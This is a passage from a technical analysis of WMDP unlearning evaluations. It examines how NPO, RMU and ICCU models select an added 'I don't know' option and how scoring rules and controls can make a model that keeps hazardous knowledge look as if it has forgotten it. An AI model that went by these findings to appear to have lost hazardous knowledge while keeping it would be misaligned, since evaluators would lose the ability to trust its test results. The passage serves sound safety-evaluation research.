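The researchers tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions in medicine, general academic subjects and graduate-level science. In the most extreme setting, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. The models refused only 6% to 42% of the graduate-level questions in that setting. In settings where they should always have answered, they still refused some questions.

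The models could do the arithmetic, since their refusal rate rose to between 93% and 99% when Wu and colleagues replaced the exam question with a pure gamble under the same extreme rule. They seem to have had difficulty combining three tasks: answering the question, estimating the chance of being right and weighing the points. Giving the models each task in a separate prompt helped a lot. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 8, the average score on the graduate-level questions rose from −3.47 to −1.31, though a perfect paper would score 1 and refusing every question would score 0.

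Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, tested newer models on 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions from which they had deleted the correct answer. They had already excluded questions where another option might also be correct. The models wrote out their reasoning, then either chose one of the nine remaining options or output "ABSTAIN". In the prompt, Kim and Jung offered 4 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and told the models to abstain if none of the choices was correct.

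To rule out ignorance as the explanation, the researchers looked separately at questions each model had answered correctly in all three attempts at the original version. Even on these, GPT-5 picked a wrong option 10.2% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 19.4% and GPT-4.1-nano 45.5%. In one case, GPT-5-mini calculated an answer of about 1.582, couldn't find it in the list and chose 1.618 as the closest.

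Changing the penalty from half a point to two points moved the rate of wrong picks by at most 1.5 percentage points across the six models in this comparison. The wording of the instruction had a much larger effect. Gemini-3.0-Flash picked a wrong option 9.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned that every option might be wrong, but 32.5% of the time when the only instruction was to abstain if unsure.

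Mathematics questions may also make the models look better, because a model can calculate an answer and check whether it is in the list. On 340 questions from a range of MMLU subjects, with three options left after the deletion, GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option on 42.2% of the questions it had previously got right every time, compared with 12.8% for mathematics. The two sets differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the MMLU questions are closer to WMDP.

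Neither study listed abstention as a lettered option, and both let the models reason before answering, so their rates don't carry over directly to a five-option WMDP test. But the results make it less likely that ordinary models avoid "I don't know" only because wrong guesses aren't penalised. They also suggest that a small change to the instructions could change how often a model selects refusal by 20 percentage points or more, without changing what it knows.

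### Hazardous or unknown

*Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) sorts refusals into cases where a model should not comply, for example because the request is harmful, and cases where it cannot, for example because the information is missing or unknown. A model may decline a WMDP question for either reason. "I don't know" belongs to the second group, but safety training mostly teaches the first kind of refusal, which WMDP's subject matter would trigger.

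Safety refusals and "I don't know" answers share wording. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) gives "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" as a typical safety refusal. This refusal starts with the same word as "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the option that Reisizadeh and colleagues added to WMDP. Under max-sequence scoring, this overlap can raise the option's score.

As an invented example, suppose a model begins its reply with "Sorry" 40% of the time on a hazardous question and 0.1% of the time on a harmless one. If the rest of the "I don't know" option follows with a probability of 2% in both cases, the whole option has a probability of 0.8% on the hazardous question and 0.002% on the harmless one, a 400-fold difference due to the hazard alone. The real difference would be smaller, because "Sorry" is more likely to lead to "but I can't help" after a hazardous question.

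The effect depends on how a model usually words its refusals. Nearly all of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals in the experiment by Epifantsev and colleagues began with "I", so that model's safety training would probably boost an option reading "I don't know" more than one beginning with "Sorry".

Knowledge-based and safety-based refusals overlap in more than their wording. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared the two inside three ordinary chat models and a version of each with extra refusal training. They built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In a typical set, one prompt might ask for the phone number of somebody who doesn't exist, which the model can't know, and another for a real person's private number, which it shouldn't give. The other two were similar requests that the model could properly answer.

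For each kind of refusal, the researchers subtracted the activations on the answerable prompts from those on the refused prompts and averaged the differences, which gave one direction for "cannot" and one for "should not". At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). The part they shared raised the probability of words such as "sorry" and "regret" and lowered that of words such as "yes" and "sure". The reasons for refusing became clearly distinct only in the last layers, where safety refusals became linked to words such as "illegal" and "privacy".

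The overlap was also lopsided. A simple classifier that Son and colleagues trained to recognise safety refusals from the activations was 80% to 86% accurate on refusals from ignorance. One trained on refusals from ignorance was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. A model's computation when a question looks dangerous therefore resembles much of its computation when it doesn't know the answer. This could plausibly make an "I don't know" option more attractive on hazardous questions, but the study used open-ended questions and didn't test it.

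How much this matters probably depends on the scoring rule. Max-sequence scoring is the most vulnerable because it depends on the refusal's wording. Max-token scoring with a letter-only instruction should be less vulnerable, since that instruction suppressed most of Llama's safety refusals. Some of the problem may remain, because nobody has shown that the instruction works as well when one of the letters stands for a refusal.

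If a model selects "I don't know" on WMDP because a question looks hazardous, its selections should cluster on the questions it refuses when they are open-ended. If it selects the option because it doesn't know the answer, they should cluster on the questions it gets wrong with four options. Epifantsev and colleagues found that these two groups of questions are largely unrelated in ordinary models, so a researcher could test the two explanations by checking which group the selections match more closely.

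## What adding a refusal option did to unlearned models' scores

Ordinary models hardly ever select "I don't know" when a four-option test offers it, but unlearned models can select it on most questions. In the test by Reisizadeh and colleagues, a version of Zephyr-7B unlearned with NPO selected "Sorry, I don't know the answer" on 94.2% of WMDP's biology questions.

### The accuracy that never moved

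Reisizadeh and colleagues mainly studied what happens when someone asks an unlearned model the same question many times. With random sampling, a fact that is missing from the first reply may appear in the fiftieth. Their measure, leak@*k*, is the expected score of the most revealing of *k* replies. On a multiple-choice question, this is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct.

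Even blind guessing raises this measure. If a model picks one of the four letters at random on each attempt, then

> leak@*k* = 1 − 0.75ᵏ

Random guessing on a four-option question has a 25% chance of producing at least one correct answer in one attempt, 68% in four and 99% in sixteen. The RMU version's score rose with the number of attempts, but the NPO version's stayed at 26% up to 128 attempts, at every level of randomness the researchers tried.

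The NPO model must have kept giving the same letter to the same question, because a model that guessed afresh each time could not produce a flat line. Consistent answers can still give a score close to chance, like the 26% here. For example, a model that answered C to everything would score about 25%, because C is right about that often.

The scoring method may also have contributed, since max-token scoring gives the same letter on every attempt unless the text before it changes. Reisizadeh and colleagues don't explain how they used the sampled replies in the calculation.

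The 26% matches an earlier result that Reisizadeh and colleagues cite from *Simplicity Prevails* (2024), which reports Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions as 65% before unlearning, 32% after RMU and 26% after NPO. They suspected that NPO's unlearning had been too aggressive and had disrupted the model's ability to select any answer, so they added a fifth option to see whether the model would choose it over the other four.

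### How often each model selected the refusal

Under max-sequence scoring, each option came first on the following share of questions:

| Model | A | B | C | D | E (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr-7B | 23.2% | 19.6% | 23.3% | 21.5% | 12.4% |
| After NPO | 1.3% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.4% | 94.2% |
| After RMU | 9.6% | 8.6% | 10.0% | 9.3% | 62.5% |

If these percentages cover all 1,273 biology questions (the paper's default), the NPO model chose an ordinary answer on about 74 of them, the RMU model on about 477, and the original model on about 1,115.

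The original model's refusal-selection rate of 12.4% is the baseline for the other two rows. It is well above the 2% that Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found in ordinary models, though they used different models, questions and prompts. NPO raised the rate by 82 percentage points, and RMU raised it by 50. The RMU figure depends heavily on the set-up, since Gu and colleagues found a rate of only about 9% after RMU when the model had to answer with a letter.

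Reisizadeh and colleagues describe the percentages as the "probability" of the models' choices, but they show how often the models selected each option. The NPO model ranked the refusal first on 94.2% of questions, and the table doesn't show by how much. The result also doesn't mean that the model would tell a user "I don't know" 94.2% of the time, since it tended to write gibberish when the researchers gave it open-ended questions.

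The table also omits how many of the selected answers were correct, which can't be inferred from how often each letter was picked. When the RMU model chose an ordinary answer, it picked A, B, C and D in almost the same proportions as the original model. If each letter is correct about equally often, an expert and someone guessing at random will both pick each letter about a quarter of the time.

The NPO model's few ordinary answers were less evenly spread across the options, with D making up about 40% of them. One possible reason is that question writers usually put "All of the above" last, and a stock phrase like that may keep a fairly high probability when unlearning suppresses technical language. If so, the questions the NPO model answered are an unusual sample, and its accuracy on them would be a poor guide to its accuracy on the rest.

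### Over-forgetting or effective removal

In the main text, Reisizadeh and colleagues say the 94.2% confirms that the NPO model over-forgot. In an appendix, however, they conclude from the model's written replies that NPO "effectively removes target knowledge" and is a robust unlearning method on WMDP.

Most of the evidence for over-forgetting comes from outside the table. *Simplicity Prevails* reports that NPO lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score from 59% to 44%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost 15 of its 34 points above chance. RMU lowered the score by only two points. *Simplicity Prevails* attributes the difference to RMU changing three layers while NPO changes the whole model.

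The written replies also suggest general damage. When asked in which country a certain fungus contaminates most peanuts, the NPO model replied with a string of placeholder symbols and then an instruction to write a product description for a new kitchen appliance. A model that had lost only that fact would more likely have named the wrong country or answered "I don't know".

Some WMDP questions also don't test anything dangerous. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* reports that human raters checked 128 of the cybersecurity questions and judged 20 (16%) to be harmless. The researchers therefore calculated that a model that had lost only the dangerous knowledge should score about 30% on that test, above the usual target of 25%. If a similar share of the biology questions were harmless, the NPO model must have refused most of the harmless ones too, because it gave an ordinary answer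 to only 6% of all questions. This inference is rough because the raters checked only cybersecurity questions.

The case that unlearning removed the hazardous knowledge starts with how little of it an attacker could get out of the model by three different methods. The model's letter answers were right 26% of the time, no matter how often the researchers asked. Another language model graded its replies to open-ended questions for signs of the correct answer, and the leakage score was zero. On at least 94.2% of questions, the model assigned a higher probability to the refusal than to the text of the correct answer. General damage to the model is consistent with this, since a method can destroy hazardous knowledge along with much else.

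The three measures are less independent than they look, because damage to a model's language ability can lower all of them. A model that writes gibberish will get a leakage score of zero even if it still has the hazardous knowledge, and it may also do badly when the software compares letters or whole options. This evidence supports the claim that the NPO model didn't express hazardous knowledge under these conditions, but it is much weaker evidence that the model no longer had any.

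Reisizadeh and colleagues also point to the placeholders, which they describe as masking sensitive information. Asked about the history of American anti-crop weapons, the model wrote a mostly normal sentence with placeholders where the names of weapons and operations would go. If the model was masking sensitive words, it could still distinguish them from other words, which would be evidence that the knowledge had not been removed. But the placeholders may just be noise. In one of the replies that the researchers use to illustrate their grading, a placeholder appears before the word "concentration" in a sentence that reads normally without the placeholder.

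The paper doesn't report how often the NPO model selected the refusal on harmless MMLU questions, a control that could have helped decide between the two interpretations. If the model also selected it on 94% of those questions, its choices on WMDP would mostly reflect general damage. If it selected it about as often as the original model did, the effect would be specific to hazardous subjects.

Either interpretation calls for caution, because the RMU model selected the refusal on 62.5% of the questions but still gave correct information when sampled repeatedly.

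### What happens to accuracy when a refusal counts as wrong

Suppose a model selects the refusal on a share *r* of the questions and gets a share *a* of the remaining questions right. The refusal is never the correct answer, so

> five-option accuracy = (1 − *r*) × *a*

Since *a* can't exceed 100%, five-option accuracy can't exceed 1 − *r*. The table below applies the formula to the refusal-selection rates that Reisizadeh and colleagues found. They don't report *a*, so the columns use three possible values: blind guessing, the original model's 65% accuracy on the four-option test, and a perfect score.

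| Model | *r* | Five-option accuracy if *a* = 25% | If *a* = 65% | If *a* = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.4% | 21.9% | 56.9% | 87.6% |
| After NPO | 94.2% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 5.8% |
| After RMU | 62.5% | 9.4% | 24.4% | 37.5% |

Because of its refusals, the NPO model can't score above 6%, even if unlearning removed none of the tested knowledge. The RMU model would score 24.4% even if it were as accurate as the original model on the questions it didn't refuse. A reader used to four-option tests would take that score for almost complete forgetting, because random guessing on those tests gives about 25%.

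The chance level on the five-option test depends on how often the model refuses. A guesser who refuses on a share *r* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest scores (1 − *r*)/4, which is 1.5% at the NPO model's refusal rate and 9.4% at the RMU model's. The usual 25% is the wrong comparison because it assumes a guesser who never refuses.

A score far below 25% is a sign of hidden knowledge on a four-option test, but not once a refusal option is added, because a model can then score 1.5% by refusing nearly every question and guessing on the rest.

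A fall in accuracy after adding the option therefore doesn't measure lost knowledge. Ling and colleagues tested ordinary models, with no knowledge removed, on their true-or-false puzzles. Adding "Unknown" lowered average accuracy by 19.8 percentage points, and the models selected it on 34.5% of the puzzles. The same models rarely selected "Unknown" on multiple-choice questions, and their accuracy there barely changed.

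### The numbers a five-option test should report

A single five-option score combines how often the model refuses (*r*) with how accurate it is when it doesn't (*a*), so a report should give the two separately. It should also give four-option accuracy on the same questions, using the same scoring rule.

An invented example shows what *a* adds. Suppose three models each know the answers to 20 of 100 questions and guess on the other 80. Each should get about 40 right on a four-option test. With a refusal option, each refuses on 80 questions, but they refuse on different ones:

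- A model that refuses on exactly the 80 questions it can't answer has an *a* of 100% and a five-option accuracy of 20%.
- A model that refuses at random has an *a* of about 40% and a five-option accuracy of 8%.
- A model that refuses on all 20 questions it can answer, and on 60 others, has an *a* of about 25% and a five-option accuracy of 5%.

All three models have the same refusal-selection rate and four-option accuracy. The model that chooses "I don't know" on every question whose answer it has retained gets the lowest five-option score, so it appears to have forgotten the most.

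Four-option accuracy is needed because neither *r* nor *a* says anything about the questions the model refused. Let *b* be its accuracy on those questions when it has to choose one of the four ordinary answers. Then

> four-option accuracy = (1 − *r*) × *a* + *r* × *b*

which rearranges to

> *b* = (four-option accuracy − (1 − *r*) × *a*) / *r*

The model's four-option accuracy on the questions it refused in the five-option test, *b*, is the most informative number for judging removal. Suppose the model refuses 94.2% of questions (*r*) and gets 25% of the rest right (*a*). Its five-option score is then 1.5%, regardless of *b*. If its four-option accuracy is 26%, *b* is also about 26%, so the model does no better than chance on the questions it refused. If its four-option accuracy is 60%, *b* is about 62%, so the model could have answered many of them.

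The NPO model's published 26% shouldn't be used in this formula because it comes from max-token scoring, while the refusal-selection rate comes from max-sequence scoring. Feng and colleagues found that further training could restore an unlearned model's original accuracy when they compared letters, but a similar attempt aimed at the answers' text didn't produce a similar recovery. The formula also assumes that adding the refusal option doesn't change how the model ranks the other four. If the prompt lists the options, researchers can avoid that assumption and measure *b* directly by asking the model the refused questions again without the refusal option.

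The number of remaining questions also matters. The NPO model's *a* would come from only about 74 questions, on which a blind guesser could easily score from 15% to 35%. For the RMU model's 477 questions, the range is about 21% to 29%. An *a* of 33% would be consistent with guessing for the NPO model but would suggest that the RMU model retained some knowledge.

### When the fifth option means "forbidden"

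A fifth option can also have a different purpose. Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, describe a system that makes a model behave as if it had unlearned something without changing its weights. On WMDP, it works as follows:

1. Software groups the forget-set questions by topic, and a language model writes a rule describing each group. One rule covers requests for detailed instructions on making hazardous chemical or biological agents.
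2. When a new question arrives, the software measures how similar it is to the groups. If it isn't close to any of them, the model gets an ordinary four-option question.
3. If the question is close to a group, the prompt includes the nearest rules and a fifth option, E. The prompt defines E as meaning that the question clearly matches a rule.
4. The software compares the scores of the five letters. If E is highest, it discards E and records one of A, B, C and D at random.

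Selecting E here is a judgement about the subject of the question. A model that knows the answer perfectly well should still select it. The random draw then gives these questions an expected accuracy of 25%, which Pan and Wang say reflects the goal of leaving the model at chance level. With *r* as the share of questions on which the model selects E,

> recorded accuracy = 0.25 × *r* + (1 − *r*) × *a*

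The published results for Qwen3-14B, an open-weight chat model, let us check how much of the score comes from this conversion. The "predicted" column below is calculated using only the refusal rate and the original model's accuracy, assuming the model is as accurate as before whenever it doesn't select E.

| Test | Original accuracy | Refusal rate | Predicted accuracy | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
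| WMDP biology | 79.6% | 91.1% | 29.9% | 28.9% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.9% | 88.8% | 28.7% | 28.7% |
| WMDP chemistry | 59.1% | 96.6% | 26.2% | 26.2% |
| MMLU | 74.7% | 2.8% | 73.3% | 73.3% |

The only visible difference is one percentage point in biology, which the random draws could easily produce by chance. So a model that kept all its knowledge would probably get almost exactly these scores. Pan and Wang acknowledge that the knowledge remains in the weights and that their rules only suppress it.

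A score near 25% therefore means that the system recognised most of the questions as forbidden. This is a sensible measure for the system's purpose, because a person who received only the recorded answers would learn nothing from the random letters given for flagged questions. The score meets the random-guessing standard of Liu and colleagues, but a random number generator chooses the answers to those questions.

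The same paper's comparison with other methods shows that we can learn little about a model from this score. After Pan and Wang applied NPO to Qwen3-14B for biology, cybersecurity and chemistry in turn, the model scored 26.3% on the biology questions, close to their system's 28.9%. But the NPO model had fallen to chance on general knowledge too, scoring 25.1% on MMLU, while their system scored 73.3%.

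The same conversion would make the models that Reisizadeh and colleagues tested look quite different. If the software replaced each of the NPO model's refusals with a random letter, the model would score between about 24% and 29%, however accurately it answered the remaining questions, and would seem to have forgotten almost perfectly. If the RMU model were 65% accurate whenever it didn't refuse, it would score 40% instead of 24.4%.

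ICCU's refusal rate may also be lower on new questions about the same subjects. Pan and Wang probably measured it on the same questions they used to build the rules, since the numbers of samples they give for building the rules equal the numbers of questions in the three WMDP tests. The similarity check prevents many harmless questions from being flagged. A related version, in which a model judges only whether a question matches a rule, flagged 27.4% of MMLU questions without the similarity check and 3.1% with it.

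A model's score can depend heavily on how the software treats E. On the biology questions, Qwen3-14B scores 28.9% when the software converts E to random letters. Counting E as wrong would have given it about 7%. Without the rules and the fifth option, the same weights score 79.6%. Pan and Wang print the refusal rate beneath each accuracy score, so a reader can undo the conversion.

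## Tests that replace or move the refusal option

An unlearned model may select "I don't know" on most questions because of the option's wording or because of the letter and line it occupies. Gu and colleagues ran several controls to separate these two explanations. They used WMDP's biology questions and read each choice from the first token of the model's reply.

### How the controls work

The first control keeps the special option on line E but replaces "I don't know" with an unrelated sentence, "I like the weather in California." A model that selects E because it means "I don't know" should stop selecting it when E is about the weather. If the model selects E equally often with either sentence, the wording probably isn't why it selects E.

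This control can mislead if used alone. On logic puzzles, Ling and colleagues' models selected "Cerulean" almost as often as "Unknown", apparently to express uncertainty. A model that chose the weather sentence for the same reason would seem to simply prefer line E.

The second control covers that case by moving the special option to a random position among A to E. A model that reacts to the wording, even in this odd way, will follow the option around. A model that reacts only to letters won't. Suppose it picks the five letters with fixed probabilities *p*(A) to *p*(E), whatever text stands beside them. The special option is equally likely to be on each line, so the model selects it at a rate of

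> (*p*(A) + *p*(B) + *p*(C) + *p*(D) + *p*(E)) / 5 = 20%

A random guesser scores 20% on this test, and so does a model that always answers E. A score clearly above or below 20% means that the option's wording makes the model more or less likely to choose it.

Gu and colleagues also varied the prompt, and they list seven formats. Four label the options with capital letters, and one of these adds a reminder to "just choose E" if unsure. The other three use lowercase letters or the names of Greek letters. They report the standard deviation of the refusal-selection rate across formats.

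### With the option fixed on line E

In Zephyr-7B, NPO and related methods produced much higher refusal-selection rates than the other methods did. The same models selected the weather sentence about as often. Gu and colleagues plot these results in charts, and they print exact figures for a second model:

| Model | "I don't know" as E | Weather sentence as E | Standard deviation across formats ("I don't know") |
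|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.14% | 2.36% | 23.67 points |
| NPO | 71.01% | 71.12% | 44.78 points |
| NPO+SAM | 57.14% | 57.14% | 49.49 points |
| SimNPO | 57.17% | 57.23% | 49.46 points |
| GradDiff | 0.90% | 0.82% | 2.18 points |
| IDK+AP | 9.77% | 1.86% | 11.32 points |

SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO, and NPO+SAM adds a technique to NPO that is meant to make the unlearning harder to undo. GradDiff directly raises the model's error on the forget set while training it on ordinary text.

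The second model is listed as Llama-3-8B in the table's caption but as Qwen3-8B in an appendix. Llama is more likely, because the paper's description of its experiments mentions only Zephyr and Llama, and there is a public SimNPO version of the Llama model, OPTML-Group's *SimNPO-WMDP-llama3-8b*.

For NPO and its two variants, changing the text on line E made almost no difference, but the standard deviations suggest that changing the label had a very large effect. NPO+SAM's average of 57.14% is four sevenths. A model that always selected E in four formats and never in the other three would have that average and a standard deviation of 49.49 points, which is the published figure. Four of the seven formats use a capital E, so the simplest explanation is that this model produced the token "E" whenever it was a valid label, though Gu and colleagues don't publish the rates for each format. NPO's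 figures are close to what five formats near 100% and two near zero would give.

GradDiff lowered the model's MMLU score from 63.8% to 46.2%, yet the model hardly ever chose option E, so a damaged model doesn't necessarily prefer that option. A researcher who looked only at how often the models chose the refusal option would think that NPO had taught the model to admit ignorance and GradDiff had not.

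Of the models in the table, only the original and the one trained with IDK+AP clearly responded to the wording. Each selected "I don't know" about five times as often as the weather sentence, and each answered about 71% of the four-option questions correctly. A model can therefore pass this control while keeping essentially all its knowledge of the subject.

Even this preference may depend on the prompt. The original model's rate averaged 12.14% with a standard deviation of 23.67 points, so it must have been above 50% in at least one format, probably the one with the reminder. Gu and colleagues don't explain how they adapted the reminder when line E held the weather sentence, so part of the gap between the two rates could come from that one prompt.

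### With the option shuffled

The results change completely when the special option moves around:

| Model | "I don't know", shuffled | Weather sentence, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.87% | 3.69% |
| NPO | 19.24% | 17.65% |
| SimNPO | 20.77% | 19.87% |
| GradDiff | 19.71% | 17.88% |
| RMU | 18.32% | 15.51% |
| IDK+AP | 22.36% | 19.61% |

Gu and colleagues don't name the base model for this test. It is probably Zephyr-7B, because they don't report an RMU version of the second model.

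The NPO model's rate was close to the 20% expected of a model that ignores the wording. If it had been choosing "I don't know" for its meaning, the rate would have stayed high wherever the option appeared. The small difference between NPO's two rates could easily be chance, since a rate near 20% on 1,273 questions has a margin of error of about two percentage points. The result also rules out the "Cerulean" explanation, because a model that used any odd option to express uncertainty would have chosen the weather sentence at a high rate too.

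This is the main reason Gu and colleagues call the high NPO rate spurious. They also point to how badly NPO damaged the model. The NPO version of Zephyr-7B answered 53 questions correctly on a general-knowledge test, compared with 1,591 for the original, and its score for following instructions fell from 99% to zero. It was also unusually overconfident in the first tokens of its replies. In an earlier version of the paper, they described such models as strongly avoiding the letters A to D, which could also lead the models to choose E.

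The wording can also make little difference to a less damaged model. SimNPO's version of Zephyr-7B still answered 1,332 of the general-knowledge questions and scored 95.4% for following instructions, but its two shuffled rates were less than a percentage point apart.

"Spurious" is a fair description of the NPO model's letter choices, but those choices don't show whether the model still had the hazardous knowledge. A model stuck on the letter E would select E whether or not it knew the answer. The shuffling test also can't distinguish a preference for the letter E from a preference for the last line, because E was always the last line. Researchers could separate the two preferences by labelling the lines from E down to A.

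### What the controls leave open for RMU

RMU presents a different problem, because its refusal-selection rate with E fixed was low. These are the Zephyr-7B figures:

| Model | Refusal-selection rate, E fixed | Standard deviation across formats |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.30% | 1.12 points |
| RMU | 8.79% | 12.13 points |
| RMU, then refusal tuning | 19.26% | 22.67 points |

Gu and colleagues conclude that RMU removes knowledge well but rarely leads a model to acknowledge what it doesn't know. RMU's low refusal rate when "I don't know" is always option E is weak support for the second claim, because the model may have been avoiding the letter E. Most multiple-choice tests have four options, so a model may have learned that E is seldom the answer. When the refusal option could appear on any line, RMU's rate roughly doubled, from 8.79% to 18.32%, and the original model's rate tripled. If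 the model was avoiding E, the fixed position understates refusal for RMU, whereas it overstates refusal for NPO.

There is also little sign of deliberate refusal in the shuffled rates. The RMU model selected "I don't know" 2.8 percentage points more often than the weather sentence, which is only borderline significant with this many questions. The difference was 6.2 points for the original model, so if anything, RMU made the model less sensitive to what the special option meant.

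The most revealing result is probably that the RMU model chose "I like the weather in California" on 15.51% of questions, compared with 3.69% for the original model. Somebody who had forgotten all their biology would still know that this sentence doesn't answer a question about a virus. The increase suggests that RMU impaired the model's ability to use the options on these questions, rather than only removing facts. Since RMU hardly changes the average MMLU score, the impairment seems mostly confined to hazardous or closely related subjects.

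Refusal tuning after RMU raised the average rate to 19.26%, but the rate varied widely between formats. The standard deviation implies that it was above 40% in at least one. Gu and colleagues' tables don't include a weather-sentence rate for this model or a fixed-position rate for RMU alone, so they don't show how much of either model's rate comes from the wording.

The letter test can also miss a tendency to refuse. Gu and colleagues' ReVa method pushes an RMU model's activations on hazardous text towards the pattern they show when the model declines an unanswerable question. The resulting model refused about 61% of open-ended questions but chose the refusal option only 7.18% of the time. (Another table gives 3.18% for what appears to be the same model, and 3.50% for the weather sentence.) The instruction to answer with a letter may partly explain why the model rarely chose to refuse. Epifantsev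 and colleagues found that this instruction suppressed most of the refusals that ordinary Llama gave in its own words.

### Why one study found 8.79% and another 62.5%

Reisizadeh and colleagues found that an RMU version of the same base model selected the refusal on 62.5% of the biology questions, about seven times the rate that Gu and colleagues found. The two studies differ in several ways:

| Difference | Gu and colleagues | Reisizadeh and colleagues | Could it explain the gap? |
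|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | First token, usually a letter | Probability of each option's text | Yes, possibly alone |
| Length adjustment | Not needed | Not stated | It could change the 62.5% |
| Wording | "I don't know" or a close variant | "Sorry, I don't know the answer" | Only if the text is scored |
| Prompt | Average of seven formats that ask for a label | Instruction not stated | Partly |
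| Checkpoint | Downloaded from a public site | Not named | Possibly |

The seven prompt formats can't account for the gap by themselves. No value in a set of seven can be more than about 2.45 standard deviations from the average. If the 8.79% is an average over the formats, as the figures for the second model suggest, the RMU model's rate was at most

> 8.79 + 2.45 × 12.13 ≈ 38.5%

in any of them. That includes the format that told the model to choose E if it was unsure. A prompt with no instruction about letters might produce a higher rate, but Gu and colleagues didn't test one.

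The refusal's wording probably matters little when the model chooses by letter. Replacing the refusal with a sentence about the weather changed RMU's shuffled rate by less than three points, so adding "Sorry" and "the answer" to the refusal would probably change it even less. Under max-sequence scoring, the same small edit could have a large effect because the exact words determine the score.

Both studies also tested Zephyr-7B before unlearning, and the rates were 3.30% and 12.4%. Different RMU checkpoints can't explain that gap, so the way the researchers ran the test must matter. But the gap is much larger after RMU, which raised the rate by about 5 points in one study and 50 in the other. Either the RMU checkpoints behave differently, or RMU lowers the probability of the answers' text without making the model more likely to choose the letter E.

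The second explanation seems more likely because it requires only that technical answers became harder for the model to predict while a stock phrase stayed fairly easy, and such a change would barely affect the letter test. Different checkpoints could still be the cause, since RMU has several settings that control how strongly it disturbs the model. Running both scoring rules on one RMU checkpoint, with the same prompt and refusal sentence, would mostly settle which explanation is right without new training.

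### Why shuffling doesn't test content scoring

Gu and colleagues' conclusion about NPO doesn't apply to the 94.2% that Reisizadeh and colleagues found for their NPO model. Max-sequence scoring doesn't use the letters, so a preference for the letter E can't have produced that figure directly. The figure needs a different explanation and a different control.

Shuffling can't serve as that control. If the prompt contains only the question, an option's score depends only on the question and the option's own text, so moving the refusal from E to B would leave every score unchanged. The RMU model would still select it on exactly 62.5% of questions. By the letter test's reasoning, such a stable rate would look like genuine refusal, but it would be equally stable if the refusal scored highest only because its wording was easy to predict.

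The order of options listed in the prompt can affect the scores a little. For instance, a model may be more likely to repeat the option it read last. Shuffling the options would detect this kind of copying, but it would not remove any advantage an option has because its wording is a common phrase.

### The control that is missing

The equivalent of the weather test is to score an unrelated fluent sentence by its content. In the earlier invented example of max-sequence scoring, unlearning left the correct answer with a total of −24.0, each distractor with −25.6 and the refusal with −14.4. Suppose an unrelated sentence of the same length scored −20.0. It would score below the refusal but above all four answers, so a test that offered it in place of the refusal would record it as the model's choice. The refusal's high score would then be weak evidence that the model recognised its ignorance,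 because unlearning had made the answers less probable than even an irrelevant sentence. If the unrelated sentence scored −30.0 instead, fluency alone couldn't explain why the refusal scored highest.

No published study appears to have run this control. Reisizadeh and colleagues' table includes only the refusal sentence. In the closest work, Feng and colleagues compared letter scoring with text scoring on the same biology questions but didn't add a fifth option.

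The weather sentence would be an imperfect control. "Sorry, I don't know the answer" is a natural reply to a question, while "I like the weather in California" isn't, so the model could pick the refusal just because it fits the conversation. A better experiment would also include a stock reply that fits but doesn't express ignorance, such as "That is a very interesting question". It would need several sentences of each kind, all about as long as the refusal and about as probable before unlearning. Otherwise a difference after unlearning might only reflect an earlier one.

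They could then compare how much each sentence's log-probability changed during unlearning. If the log-probabilities of the refusal and the stock replies changed by similar amounts while those of the answers fell sharply, the 62.5% would be weak evidence that the RMU model recognised its own ignorance. If only the refusal became more probable, and only on hazardous questions, it would be much more reasonable to say that the model had learned to decline.

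## Why unlearning can make a refusal the highest-scoring answer

An added refusal option can score highest because unlearning raised its score or because unlearning lowered the other options' scores by more. Each method's training loss, the quantity that training minimizes, shows which of these effects, if either, the method is designed to produce. NPO and RMU are designed to produce neither, so any refusals that result are side effects.

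### NPO's loss names no replacement

NPO is a cut-down version of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies and rewards it for favouring the better one. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, treated each forget-set text as the worse reply and left out the better one. For one text, let *p* be the new model's probability of the text, *q* the original model's probability and *b* a setting called the inverse temperature. Then

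> NPO loss = (2/*b*) × log(1 + (*p*/*q*)ᵇ)

The loss shrinks towards zero as *p* does. Its gradient shows how hard training pushes at each point. Since *q* is fixed, a small change in log *p* changes (*p*/*q*)ᵇ by *b* × (*p*/*q*)ᵇ times as much. Differentiating the logarithm divides this by 1 + (*p*/*q*)ᵇ, and the *b* cancels the one in 2/*b*. Multiplying top and bottom by *q*ᵇ gives

> gradient of the loss = 2*p*ᵇ / (*p*ᵇ + *q*ᵇ) × gradient of log *p*

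Gradient ascent, the older method that NPO was meant to improve on, uses the same gradient of log *p* with a constant weight of 1. NPO's weight also starts at 1, because *p* equals *q* before training, and then fades as the text becomes less probable. How soon it fades depends heavily on *b*:

| Fall in the text's log-probability | Weight if *b* = 0.1 | Weight if *b* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
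| 10 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.54 |

A fall of 100 in log-probability is not extreme for a long text, since a 500-token passage reaches it if each token loses 0.2. Fan and colleagues searched values of *b* between 0.01 and 0.1 when they applied NPO to WMDP. At 0.01, the training gradient would still be at about half strength for a passage that had already become 10⁴³ times less probable.

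The NPO loss doesn't reward a refusal or any other particular output. Adding "I don't know" as the preferred response would turn NPO back into DPO.

### Where the freed probability goes

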